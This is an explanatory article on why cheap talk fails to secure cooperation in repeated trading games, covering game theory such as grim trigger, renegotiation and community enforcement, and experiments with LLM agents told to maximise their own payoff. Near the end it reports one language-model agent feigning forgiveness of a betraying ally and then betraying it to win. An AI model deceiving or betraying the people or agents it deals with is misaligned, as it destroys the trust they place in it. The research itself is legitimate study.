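# Why communication alone does not secure cooperation among self-interested LLM agents in repeated trading games

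## What is a repeated trading game, and why would a trader cheat?

A repeated trading game is a model of exchange in which the same traders meet over many rounds and decide each time whether to hand over the goods they promised. Economists and philosophers use these games to study how cooperation survives or fails among self-interested parties. Computer scientists have recently used programs built on large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) as the traders. The programs can send each other any message but cannot force a delivery, and the researchers observe whether trade continues.

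### Software that trades for someone

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model to read a situation, write messages and choose actions. In a simulated market, the model receives text listing the agent's stock, its past dealings with each partner and the offers awaiting a reply. The model outputs text, and ordinary software updates stocks and scores based on the chosen action, such as accepting an offer.

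Outside the laboratory, agents already search, text and shop on people's behalf, according to PYMNTS's *Startups Raise $515 Million to Build AI Agents Their Own Internet* (2026). *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) reports European research in which consumers seemed comfortable taking advice from AI, but most were not yet ready to let an agent control their money.

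In December 2025, Anthropic ran *Project Deal*, an experiment in which its model Claude bought and sold personal belongings for staff at its San Francisco office. Sixty-nine employees took part with $100 each, and NDTV reports that Anthropic turned a short interview with each of them into instructions for that person's agent. In a week, the agents struck 186 deals, over goods ranging from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls. The employees then exchanged the goods in person, so the agents could not take an item and give nothing back.

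A trading game gives agents an opportunity to cheat. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes agents from different providers, serving users with different goals, that buy services from one another on a platform whose designer may have little control over their objectives. An agent that does its best for its own user can look much like a selfish one to the other party in the deal.

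Experimenters make an LLM agent self-interested by instructing it, in the prompt (the text the model receives before it acts), to maximise its own payoff and give no weight to anyone else's. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) ran a simulated marketplace and told every agent that it had no loyalty to other agents and no obligation to cooperate. Their prompt ends by listing what the agent should disregard: "not the group's welfare, not market health, not fairness". *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares six language models in abstract games, likewise instructed each model to maximise its own total points.

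A language model told to be selfish does not become the perfectly calculating player of economic theory. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) notes that a model in a marketplace is sensitive to its prompt and may not respond to a rule designed for a rational opponent. The theory below therefore shows what would benefit a self-interested trader, but experiments are needed to find out what LLM agents do.

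### Two traders and four payoffs

Suppose two traders, A and B, can each make a good that costs its maker 1 point and is worth 3 points to the other trader. The maker has no use for it. Ng and Shen use the same cost and value in their marketplace.

If both deliver, each spends 1 point making a good and receives one worth 3, ending 2 points ahead. Those points are the gains from trade, the extra value created when goods pass to those who value them more. If A cheats by taking B's good and making nothing in return, A gains 3 points and B loses 1. If both cheat, neither makes anything and both stay at 0.

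| | B delivers | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A delivers** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets −1, B gets 3 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 3, B gets −1 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

If B delivers, A earns 2 by delivering and 3 by cheating. If B cheats, A loses 1 by delivering and nothing by cheating. In both cases A is better off by 1 if it cheats, because it avoids the cost of making the good.

A gains as much by cheating when it fully trusts B as when it expects B to cheat. If A believes that B will deliver with probability *q*, A earns an average of 3*q* − 1 by delivering and 3*q* by cheating, so cheating earns it 1 more whatever the value of *q*. A does not need to know B's costs or preferences either, because this difference depends only on A's own payoffs.

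Researchers in this field call cheating "defection." In a trade, it means taking the benefit without delivering one's side. In more abstract games, it means choosing the action that benefits oneself at the group's expense. Defection is better for A whatever B does, so game theorists say that it dominates delivery.

A game with payoffs in this order is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two arrested accomplices. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both stay silent than if both confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes the game using four payoffs: the temptation *T* for cheating an honest partner, the reward *R* when both cooperate, the punishment *P* when both defect, and the sucker's payoff *S* for cooperating alone. The dilemma requires *T* > *R* > *P* > *S*. In the trading example, they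 are 3, 2, 0 and −1.

The encyclopedia also has a version about trade. Bill has a blue cap and Rose has a red one, and each prefers the other's colour. Each must choose whether to keep their cap or give it away, and each would rather have two caps than one. If each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3, a swap leaves each with 3, and no swap leaves each with 1. Someone who keeps their cap and also receives the other has 4, and someone who gives their cap away for nothing has 0. Subtracting the 1 that each person started with gives the table above. According to the entry, any market for mutually beneficial exchange will need to overcome the dilemma or avoid it.

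Two self-interested traders are usually expected to end up in an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Mutual honesty is not an equilibrium, because either trader could raise its payoff from 2 to 3 by cheating. If only one trader cheats, that is not an equilibrium either, because the victim could raise its payoff from −1 to 0 by no longer delivering. If both cheat, a trader who starts delivering alone drops from 0 to −1, so neither has a reason to change. Mutual cheating is therefore the only equilibrium of the game, even though both traders would prefer mutual honesty.

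The same conflict can arise among any number of players. In a social dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but all do worse if all defect than if all cooperate. One of the games in CoopEval has three players, each with 1 point to keep or put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.5 and divide it equally. A player who contributes a point gets only half of it back, so keeping it always leaves that player with more points. But if all three contribute, each finishes with 1.5 points, compared with 1 if nobody does.

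Real traders can usually walk away, and Ng and Shen's agents could also reject an offer. Refusing protects a trader but gives it no reason to be honest. In the two-trader example, refusing has a payoff of 0. If the partner will deliver, cheating is still the best choice, with a payoff of 3 compared with 2 for delivering. If the partner will cheat, refusing is no worse than cheating, and both are better than delivering. The encyclopedia discusses a variant in which staying out has a somewhat higher payoff than mutual defection. In that variant, the traders settle on not dealing at all instead of cheating each other, and the gains from trade disappear.

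### Meeting again, talking and enforcing

Everything so far concerns a one-shot game, which the players play once. In a repeated game, they play the same game many times and remember what happened. In 1950, when the prisoner's dilemma was new, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The players did not always defect. The mathematician John Nash pointed out that this did not show defection to be irrational in a single play, because a hundred linked rounds are a different game from one round. In a repeated game, a player who is cheated in one round can retaliate in a later one. Tewolde gives the everyday example of a supplier who provides reliable service now to keep a valuable customer.

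Traders can also talk. Economists call messages "cheap talk" when they are free to send, bind no one and do not change the payoffs. A promise to deliver is cheap talk if breaking it carries no penalty. So is a warning about a third trader, whether true or invented. In a one-shot game, the payoffs stay the same whatever A promises B, which is why Tewolde and colleagues leave cheap talk off their list of mechanisms that can resolve a social dilemma.

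Enforcement does change the payoff table. Enforcement is any arrangement outside the agents' own goodwill that ensures delivery or penalizes non-delivery. Suppose a court fines every cheater *f* points. Cheating then earns 3 − *f* against an honest partner and −*f* against another cheater, while delivery still earns 2 and −1. Any fine above 1 makes delivery the better choice in both cases. If the court catches only half of the cheaters, the fine has to exceed 2. An escrow service needs no fine. It holds both goods until both have arrived, which rules out the two outcomes in which one trader takes both goods, for traders who use it.

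With more than two traders, it also matters who can trade with and privately message whom. This fixed pattern is called a trade network. Ng and Shen gave each agent seven to nine neighbours and barred it from trading with anyone else, reasoning that people mostly deal with those they know.

### What it means for cooperation to fail

When writers say that cooperation "fails" or "collapses", they may mean any of several things. Suppose ten traders each meet every other trader once, on the terms in the table. If everyone delivers every time, each trader earns 18 points and the market produces 180.

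The plainest form of collapse is that trade stops. If all ten traders cheat at every meeting, or all refuse to deal, the market produces nothing, as one-shot theory predicts for self-interested traders.

A market can also fall short of its potential without any cheating. Suppose all ten traders are honest but cautious, and each deals with only six of the other nine. Each trader earns 12 points and the market produces 120, a third less than it could. A researcher who counted only broken promises would miss this loss.

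Trade can also be open to exploitation by a few. Suppose nine traders always deliver and one always cheats. Each honest trader makes 2 points from each of its eight honest partners and loses 1 to the cheat, so it earns 15. The cheat takes 3 points from each of nine victims and earns 27. The market still produces 162 points, nine-tenths of its potential and well above the cautious market, but the trader who never delivers earns the most. Any one of the honest nine could raise its own earnings from 15 to 24 by cheating as well. Even so, a trader who always delivers makes a net gain as long as more than one in three of its partners does the same, because the 2 points from one good exchange offset the losses from two bad ones.

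The measure researchers choose affects which of these problems they see. Tewolde and colleagues rescale payoffs so that 0 means universal defection and 1 means full cooperation. On that scale, the cautious market would score 0.67 and the exploited one 0.9, even though only the exploited market contains a cheater. Ng and Shen add up only the honest agents' earnings, which prevents a cheater's gains from inflating the result but also leaves out how profitable cheating was.

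The distinction matters for Ng and Shen's main claim that defection among unconstrained self-interested agents causes the gains from trade to "collapse". In their marketplace with messaging and no added enforcement, honest agents' average earnings fell from 318 points in the first fifty rounds to 283 in the last fifty, when nearly half the traders were cheats that the researchers had planted. That 11 percent drop is a real loss to the honest traders, but trade had not stopped.

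## Can talk change what a rational trader does?

In a single trade, no message gives a self-interested trader a reason to deliver. If two traders may meet again, talk can help them settle on an honest arrangement, but only if the prospect of future trade already makes honesty in their interest. Both results follow from simple arithmetic on the example in which a trader loses 1 point by making a good that is worth 3 points to the other trader.

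### Talking before a single trade

Suppose A and B can exchange as many messages as they like and then trade once. Each decides whether to deliver without seeing the other's decision. Their conversation may change how likely A thinks B is to deliver, but A still scores 1 point more by cheating, whatever B does.

Suppose A plans to deliver after some conversation that could take place. A would earn 1 point more by cheating after that conversation and keeping the rest of the plan, so the plan cannot be part of an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to B, so in equilibrium both traders cheat after every conversation and finish with 0, as they would without talking.

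A conditional promise such as "I will deliver if you do" does not help, because neither trader sees the other's choice in time to act on it. Letting B choose second does not help either. Once A has delivered, B has a good worth 3 points and saves 1 point by making nothing in return. A can foresee this, so A will not deliver first.

Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, make the same argument about two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, whose joint project is a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets a payoff 1 higher by slacking, whatever the other does, so Susan's announcement that she will work hard gives neither of them a reason to do so. Tewolde and colleagues group cheap talk (citing Farrell's 1987 *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*) with two other devices that leave defection dominant. In one, a leader publicly commits to a strategy before the other player chooses. In the other, a third party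 recommends an action to each player. A trader advised to deliver still gains a point by not delivering.

The proof assumes that traders care only about their points. Farrell and Rabin note that people playing for moderate stakes often behave as if mutual cooperation carried a reward of its own. Suppose A would feel 2 points worse for cheating an honest partner. Cheating is then worth 1 point to A instead of 3 when B delivers, and delivering is the better choice once A thinks B is at least 50 percent likely to deliver. A promise that raises A's estimate from 40 to 60 percent would lead A to deliver instead of cheat.

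An LLM agent told to maximise its own payoff may still have some motives other than self-interest. *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a tension between a language model's training as a helpful assistant and the demands of competitive play, which makes the model especially sensitive to what other agents do and write. If talk makes an LLM agent more honest in a one-shot trade, it must be because the agent is not purely self-interested or has miscalculated.

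### Promises that the speaker wants to keep

Talk works well when the speaker and listener want the same outcome. In another of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a company wants to give an able applicant a demanding job and a less able one an easy job. If the applicant also wants the job that suits her ability, she has no reason to lie about it, and the company can believe her. If she wants the demanding job regardless, the company learns nothing from her claim to be able. Traders discussing which goods they need also have no reason to lie, since a trader short of timber gains nothing by asking for salt. Talk can therefore help them find a worthwhile exchange even when it cannot ensure that they deliver the goods.

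Farrell and Rabin apply two tests to statements about what the speaker will do. A message is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. Suppose two friends want to eat together and can choose among several equally good restaurants, and one says, "I'm going to the second one." The message is self-committing because a listener who believes it will go there, so the speaker will want to go there too. It is self-signaling because a speaker who was going somewhere else would not want to send the friend to the wrong place.

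The promise "I will deliver" fails both tests in a one-shot trade. Even if B believes the promise and delivers, A earns 3 points by breaking it and 2 by keeping it. A also wants B to deliver whether or not A plans to, because B's good is worth 3 points to A.

The stag hunt falls between these two cases. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose whether to hunt stag or rabbits. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch rabbits alone. The table gives Artemis's payoff first.

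| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Calliope hunts stag, Artemis gets 9 by joining her and 8 by hunting rabbits, so hunting stag together is an equilibrium. Hunting rabbits separately is another. In the trading example, however, a trader gains by leaving an honest partner unpaid. Stag is the better choice for Artemis only if she thinks Calliope is at least 7/8 likely to hunt it. A promise to hunt stag is self-committing, so talk could give her that confidence.

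Aumann (1990), in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing*, objected that even here Calliope should ignore the promise. Suppose Artemis has privately decided to hunt rabbits. She gets 8 if Calliope goes after the stag and 7 if Calliope competes for the rabbits, so she still wants Calliope to believe they will both hunt the stag. She would make the same promise whether she meant it or not. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann as saying that an agreement to play the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do".

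Farrell and Rabin see the force of this argument but suspect that talk would get the hunters to cooperate anyway. Experiments partly support both sides. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) found that communication moved people's play towards the better equilibrium in simple coordination games. But the effect depended on the payoffs and, as Aumann had argued, agreements were fragile where each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice.

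### When another round may follow

Repetition can make a trade closer to a stag hunt. Suppose another round follows each one with probability δ, and both traders play grim trigger, which means they deliver until somebody cheats and then never deliver again.

If both traders follow it, A earns 2 points now, 2 more if a second round takes place, 2 more if a third does, and so on. Its expected total is

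2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2/(1 − δ).

If A cheats now, it earns 3 points and then nothing, because B stops delivering for good. Honesty is at least as profitable when 2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3.

At δ = 1/3, the traders can expect to play 1.5 rounds. At δ = 0.8, the value Tewolde and colleagues used in their main experiments, they can expect to play five, and A can expect 10 points from trading honestly but only 3 from cheating in the first round. A does not gain by cheating later either, because the expected number of remaining rounds is the same however many have passed, so A faces the same comparison each round.

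The threat must also be one that a trader would carry out. Once one trader has stopped delivering, the other would lose a point every round by continuing to deliver. Neither gains by abandoning the punishment alone, so the pair of strategies is an equilibrium after a betrayal as well as before one. Game theorists call such an equilibrium subgame perfect.

*Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication* (Andres, 2024) gives the threshold for other payoffs as (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*). The numerator is what a trader gains by cheating an honest partner once. The denominator is the difference between the payoff from cheating an honest partner and the payoff from mutual cheating. With *T* = 3, *R* = 2 and *P* = 0, the threshold is again 1/3.

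Traders can use a shorter punishment than a permanent one if the future matters more to them. Suppose both stop delivering for a single round after a betrayal and then resume. The cheat gains 1 point at once and loses 2 points with probability δ, so honesty is rational only if δ ≥ 1/2. If they stop for two rounds, the threshold is about 0.37. Permanent punishment, or grim trigger, works at a lower δ than either, but a single accidental failure to deliver ends the partnership for good.

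Messages do not appear in any of these calculations. If δ is 0.25, a trader who cheats gains 1 point and gives up future trade with an expected value of two-thirds of a point. A promise to be a loyal partner for many years does not change either number. Talk could help only if it changed the facts that determine these numbers, for instance if the traders actually arranged to meet more often.

### Many equilibria, and what talk can do about them

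Above the threshold, honest trade is one equilibrium among many. This follows from the folk theorem, which Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) prove in several forms in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. Under the theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others can hold that player to. In the trading example this minimum is 0, because a trader who never delivers cannot lose anything. If δ is close enough to 1, traders can therefore sustain any mixture of the four outcomes that gives both of them a positive average payoff.

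Some of these equilibria are lopsided. Suppose A delivers in every round and B only in every other round, and both stop for good if either deviates. Over a long partnership, A averages 0.5 points per round and B 2.5. A would prefer equal terms, but 0.5 is better than nothing, and the arrangement holds if δ is at least about 0.77.

Permanent cheating is also an equilibrium at every value of δ. If B will never deliver, A loses a point with each delivery and gets nothing back. Tewolde and colleagues observe that all four cooperation mechanisms they study, including repetition, make honest play possible in equilibrium without removing the equilibrium in which everyone defects. Fudenberg and Maskin point out how abruptly the set of equilibria changes in a prisoner's dilemma with a threshold of δ = 1/2. Defection in every round is the only equilibrium until δ reaches the threshold, where many others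 appear.

Two traders above the threshold therefore have to form expectations about which equilibrium they are in, and here talk can matter. Suppose A believes that B will follow grim trigger with probability *p* and will otherwise cheat in every round. If A follows grim trigger, it expects 2/(1 − δ) points with probability *p* and loses 1 point with probability 1 − *p*. If A always cheats, it expects 3*p*. Honesty is the better choice when

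*p* ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

| Chance of another round (δ) | Confidence in the partner that A needs |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | No level is enough |
| 0.4 | 75% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 33% |
| 0.8 | 12.5% |

At δ = 0.4, a conversation that raises A's confidence in B from 50 to 80 percent makes A switch from cheating to trading honestly. At δ = 0.8, a rational trader should try honesty even if it sees a seven-in-eight chance that its partner will cheat, so talk can change little. At δ = 0.25, even certainty about B would not be enough to make A trade honestly.

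Aumann's objection applies here too. Farrell and Rabin discuss two competing firms, one of which proposes that both restrict their output until somebody breaks the agreement. The proposal is self-committing if the future matters enough, but it is not self-signaling, because a firm that planned to cheat immediately would also want its rival to restrict output. In the trading example, a trader that plans to cheat in the first round earns 3 points if its partner believes its offer of a long partnership and nothing otherwise. Farrell and Rabin still doubt that such talk is harmless, and point out that antitrust law discourages competitors from discussing prices.

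People do respond to such talk in the laboratory. Andres had 132 students in Potsdam play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with δ = 0.75, where cooperation was an equilibrium at any δ of 0.5 or above. Some pairs had a minute of free-form chat before the first round and others did not. Players earned 90 points each for mutual cooperation and 80 for mutual defection. In one version, a player who cooperated alone received 70 points, and chat raised first-round cooperation from 51 to 97 percent. In a harsher version, a player who cooperated alone received nothing, and chat raised first-round cooperation from 22 to 78 percent.

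The students' stated beliefs moved in the same direction. In the first game of the milder version, players who had chatted thought on average that their partner was 82 percent likely to cooperate, compared with 55 percent for players who had not. In the harsher version, the figures were 85 and 35 percent. Talk did not remove all doubt, because students who could chat still cooperated less often when the payoff from being cheated was lower. That payoff would have made no difference if they had been certain their partner would cooperate.

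Andres also cites an experiment in which Boczoń and colleagues varied how much the future counted, so that cooperation was an equilibrium in some games, while in others only defection was. The benefit of communication faded when only defection was an equilibrium. This matches the theory's prediction, at least for human players.

Choosing among good equilibria can cause conflict. A and B may both want to trade honestly while each argues for the lopsided arrangement that favours itself. Farrell studied a similarly structured problem, in which several firms consider entering a market that has room for only one. Cheap talk let them coordinate part of the time, but not completely if their interests conflicted even slightly. Safronov (2025), in *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, proposed a protocol for revising agreements that leaves essentially one outcome in a class of two-party games.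 In that outcome, each party's payoff is proportional to what it would gain by deviating from cooperation.

### A known last round

The threshold of 1/3 holds only if the traders are never sure that a round is the last. Suppose they know they will trade exactly ten times. In round ten there is no future trade to protect, so both cheat, whatever they have promised. Both know this in round nine, so they cheat then too, because honesty cannot earn them an honest partner in round ten. The same argument applies to every earlier round, back to the first. Fudenberg and Maskin state that when a prisoner's dilemma is repeated a fixed number of times, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

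A known maximum number of rounds has the same effect as a known length. If a market might close at any time but will close after round fifty at the latest, both traders would cheat in round fifty if they reached it. Knowing this, they would also cheat in round forty-nine, and so on back to the first round. This is why Tewolde and colleagues call it crucial that players do not know when the repetition ends.

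In practice, people often cooperate for much of a long game with a known end. Fudenberg and Maskin discuss an explanation by Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, in which each player is slightly unsure what kind of opponent it faces. A simplified calculation for the trading example suggests that a little doubt might be enough. Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B delivers until cheated, even in the last round, and that otherwise B always cheats. In a game of *N* rounds, A can expect 3*p* points if it cheats from the start. If A instead plans to deliver until the last round and then cheat, but stops delivering earlier if B cheats, it can expect (2*N* + 2)*p* − 1 points. The second plan is at least as good as the first when *p* ≥ 1/(2*N* − 1), which is about 5 percent for ten rounds.

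The full theory is harder, because a self-interested B might pretend to be the honest type and time its own betrayal. But it gives traders a motive to look reliable that is missing from the backward argument. Messages alone are weak evidence of reliability, since a cheat also wants its partner to believe that it always honours its deals. A record of costly deliveries is better evidence, but does not guarantee an honest last round. Fudenberg and Maskin warn that predictions depend on which small departures from rationality a theorist assumes, and that different assumptions can produce any outcome the folk theorem allows for an endless game.

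### Talking after a betrayal

If the traders can talk after someone cheats as well as before, messages may weaken the threat that kept them honest. Suppose A has cheated and grim trigger now requires both to stop delivering for good. From the next round onwards, each would earn nothing under this punishment, whereas a return to honest trade would bring each an expected 10 points at δ = 0.8. A can apologise and propose that they carry on as before, and B would gain as much as A by agreeing.

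But if A expects B to agree, A no longer loses anything by cheating. It earns 3 points in the round when it cheats and 2 in each later round, for an expected total of 11 instead of 10. It can then cheat and apologise again. If A does this every round, B loses a point each time and would do better never to deliver.

In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue that players who could agree on a good arrangement at the outset should be able to agree on one again after a betrayal, so they doubt that players would carry out punishments that hurt both sides. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if it never requires the players to continue in a way that both like less than another continuation of the same equilibrium. Grim trigger fails this test because, after a betrayal, both traders would prefer to return to the honest trade they began with.

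The two traders here have the same payoffs as the players in Farrell and Maskin's prisoner's dilemma example, where cooperation survives renegotiation because a player who cheats does penance. If A cheats, A delivers for a time while B delivers nothing, and then both go back to honest trade. B earns 3 points per round during the penance, more than it earns from honest trade, so it has no reason to let A off.

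One round of penance is enough to deter cheating when δ is at least 1/3, the same threshold as for grim trigger. By cheating, A gains 1 point now but, if there is another round, loses 3 points in it, because it gets −1 instead of 2. Cheating therefore brings no net gain if 3δ ≥ 1. A must also be willing to complete the penance, which means giving up 1 point to restore future trade worth 2δ/(1 − δ). That trade is worth at least 1 point when δ ≥ 1/3.

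Van Damme's *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (1986) had already shown that sufficiently patient players can use punishments that profit the punisher to sustain every outcome the folk theorem allows. In *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989), Farrell and Maskin acknowledged that this contradicted a claim in early versions of their work, and confirmed that cooperation survives at the same values of δ as before. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon's *A note on "Renegotiation in repeated games"* (2019) later identified a faulty step in the proof of Farrell and Maskin's general theorem and repaired the proof with slightly stricter conditions. The calculation for the two traders does not rely on that step.

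Renegotiation does limit cooperation in some other games. Farrell and Maskin find that when two firms compete on price, a collusive agreement survives only if each firm receives nearly a third of the profits. A firm with a smaller share has too little to lose, and its rival cannot punish it harshly enough while still benefiting.

The effect of talk after a betrayal depends on what the traders agree to. A demand for compensation can still deter betrayal, while a free pardon removes the deterrent. A trader might also discourage requests for a pardon by punishing whoever makes one. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games* treats a proposal to change the plan as a move in the game and compares it to bribery, where a person who exposes a bribe may earn a reward while the briber faces punishment.

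Experimenters can prevent renegotiation by limiting when players talk. Andres allowed chat only before the first round because players who could write in every round might apologise for a defection and renegotiate. O'Neill and colleagues let language-model agents talk throughout a four-player conquest game and make private deals that nothing enforced. In one game, the agent playing Blue betrayed its ally Yellow. Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, restored the alliance, used Blue's support for several more turns, and then betrayed Blue to win.

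## What changes when each trader has several partners in a network?

In a market with several possible partners, a trader that loses one can turn to another. The two-trader threshold of δ ≥ 1/3 was based on the assumption that a trader that cheats loses all its future trade, but having other partners removes most of that loss. Communication also has a new use in this market, because a victim can warn the traders the cheater would approach next.

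### Spare partners make cheating cheap

Suppose A needs only one deal per round, on the same terms as before, and has eight possible partners who never tell each other how A behaved. Each partner delivers until A cheats it, then refuses to deal with A again. If A cheats one partner, A gains 1 point and trades with another in the next round. A loses nothing by cheating, so patience gives it no reason to be honest, however close δ is to 1.

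A can repeat this until it has one partner left, and only then does it face the two-trader problem. At δ = 0.9, cheating seven partners in turn and trading honestly with the eighth brings A an expected 25 points, compared with 20 for trading honestly with all eight. Partners who foresee this will not deliver to A.

The result depends on how easily A can replace a partner. If A must go one round without trade to find a new partner, cheating gains 1 point and loses 2 with probability δ, so A has no reason to cheat when δ ≥ 1/2. If A can trade with all eight partners in every round, it has no unused partner to replace one it loses. Losing any partner then means losing 2 points in every later round, and the threshold is 1/3 again.

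### When news of cheating travels

Now suppose the partners talk. After A cheats, all its other partners learn of it with probability *p* and refuse to deal with A from then on. Otherwise nobody hears, and A carries on as before. Cheating gains A 1 point now and, with probability *p*, costs it all its later trade, worth 2δ/(1 − δ). Honesty pays when

*p* ≥ (1 − δ)/(2δ).

At δ = 0.9, a 6 percent chance of exposure is enough to keep A honest. At δ = 0.5, the chance has to be 50 percent, and below δ = 1/3 even certain exposure would not deter A. The same expression gave the confidence that A needed in a single partner, because in both cases A weighs 1 point against a chance of future trade.

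News of cheating can also be certain to arrive but slow. Suppose A cheats a new partner every round until the news reaches its potential partners after *L* rounds, and then never trades again. Honest trade is at least as good for A if δ^*L* ≥ 1/3.

| Chance of another round (δ) | Lowest chance of exposure that deters A | Most rounds of cheating before exclusion that still deter A |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1 |
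| 0.8 | 12.5% | 4 |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 10 |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 21 |

Reports deter cheating only if they depend on what A did. Suppose that after a round in which A was honest, a false accusation drives away all its partners with probability *f*. Honest trade is then worth less, and the condition for honesty becomes *p* − *f* ≥ (1 − δ + δ*f*)/(2δ). At δ = 0.9, increasing *f* from 0 to 10 percent raises the required *p* from 6 to 21 percent. If accusations are equally likely whether or not A cheats, A always does better by cheating.

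A must also be unable to escape the news by changing its name. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, a survey of the game theory, points out that users of an online platform can usually quit and rejoin under another name. One remedy, which Friedman and Resnick studied, is to make newcomers trade on poor terms at first. In the trading example, a newcomer might have to deliver once for nothing. A trader that cheated and rejoined would then gain 1 point from cheating and lose 3 in the next round, which deters cheating if δ ≥ 1/3.

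Cheap talk could therefore sustain honest trade in a market that could not sustain it otherwise. This works only if the victim wants to report, and listeners believe the report and act on it. Having other partners makes it easier for listeners to act, because a listener who can trade with someone else loses nothing by refusing A. And if A expects everyone to refuse, it has no reason to treat any of them honestly.

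### Distrust that spreads without messages

Traders can punish a cheat without communicating. Kandori (1992), in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, showed that a community whose members keep changing partners can sustain cooperation even when each knows only its own experience. Each trader delivers until somebody cheats it, and then cheats everyone it meets. Its victims do the same, so cheating spreads like a contagion until it reaches the original cheat's future partners.

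Suppose ten traders pair up at random each round, with δ = 0.8. A trader that starts cheating and continues can expect to earn about 7.3 points before distrust takes over, compared with 10 from honest trade. Among a thousand traders, it can expect at least 12.8 points by cheating. The number of cheats can at most double each round, so distrust takes at least ten rounds to reach everyone, and until then the first cheat still meets many trusting partners.

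Larger markets therefore need more patient traders, but the patience required grows slowly. The number of cheats roughly doubles each round at first, so a market a thousand times larger adds only about ten rounds to the delay.

A victim may also be reluctant to pass the distrust on. If it expects most of the market to still be honest, it might prefer to keep delivering, which would slow the collapse. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, dealt with this by making the punishment milder. In one version, a random public signal occasionally prompts everyone to start cooperating again. Ellison found that this arrangement works without excessive patience and despite a few mistakes, even when traders cannot recognise one another.

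Cooperation in a large anonymous market breaks down if a few traders always cheat. Wolitzky describes a result, proved with Takuo Sugaya, for markets in which each trader has a small, independent chance of being a permanent cheat. If the market is big enough, average payoffs fall close to what they would be if everyone cheated, however patient the other traders are. One more cheat hardly changes how traders treat each other, so a self-interested trader loses almost nothing by cheating too.

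Wolitzky concludes that communities with some incorrigible members need punishments aimed at individuals, which require extensive information and communication. This applies to the marketplace of Ng and Shen, who planted cheats among their agents. General distrust would have punished the honest traders as well as the cheats, whereas a message that names a cheat lets honest traders keep trading with each other.

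### Why a victim might keep quiet

Targeted punishment depends on victims naming the cheat, and Ali and Miller (2016), in *Ostracism and Forgiveness*, asked whether doing so is in the victims' interest. Their example has three people, Ann, Bob and Carol. Each pair meets at random times, and the third person sees neither when they meet nor what happens. At a meeting, each person chooses a level of effort *a*, which lowers that person's payoff by *a*² and raises the partner's by *a* + *a*². If both work at the same level, each gains *a*. If one shirks while the other works, the shirker gains *a* + *a*².

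Suppose all future meetings with one partner are together worth as much as one meeting now. A pair that relies only on its own relationship can sustain an effort of 1, because shirking at effort level *a* gains *a*² and loses future cooperation worth *a*. If everyone were forced to reveal every betrayal, a shirker would lose both partners, and with them future cooperation worth 2*a*, so all three traders could sustain an effort of 2.

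Without the rule, suppose Ann shirks on Bob, who next meets Carol before she has heard about it. If Bob tells her, both of them shun Ann for good. Bob and Carol then have only each other as partners, which leaves them less to lose by cheating, so they can trust each other only up to level 1. Bob gets 1 point now and 1 from future meetings. If Bob says nothing, Carol works at level 2 while he shirks, and he gets 6 points, so he would rather cheat Carol than warn her.

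Bob tells the truth only if the agreed effort is 1 or less, and each pair could sustain that effort without any news. Ali and Miller prove that this holds for any number of players. When the community shuns cheats permanently, no player can expect a higher payoff than if each pair relied on its own threats. Their model lets victims hide betrayals but not invent them. Letting victims invent betrayals would only give them more ways to mislead, so the negative result would still hold.

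The proof requires a victim to report truthfully even when everyone except its present partner has cheated it. With three people, a single betrayal creates this situation. A trader with seven other honest partners still has their trade to lose, so it has less to gain by hiding one betrayal. But as more of the traders around it cheat, its position becomes more like Bob's.

Forgiveness gives Bob a better reason to speak. If the community will readmit Ann later, Bob can look forward to working with her again. Cheating Carol would delay that, because he too would have to wait for forgiveness. Ali and Miller prove that temporary shunning can sustain more cooperation than permanent shunning if people are patient enough or the group is large enough. With the values in the example, four people are enough. Cheating still hurts Ann because she must wait a random time to be forgiven, unlike the trader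 who could apologise and resume at once.

The reporting rules also matter. If Ann and Bob must simultaneously tell everyone what just happened between them, truthful reporting can be an equilibrium, because neither gains by hiding a betrayal that the other is about to reveal. But both would prefer to keep the betrayal hidden, so truthful reporting breaks down if disclosure even slightly lowers a trader's payoff or if one of them reports first. Reporting is more reliable when everyone knows when traders meet and the traders can prove what happened, because others can then treat silence about a meeting as a sign of guilt.

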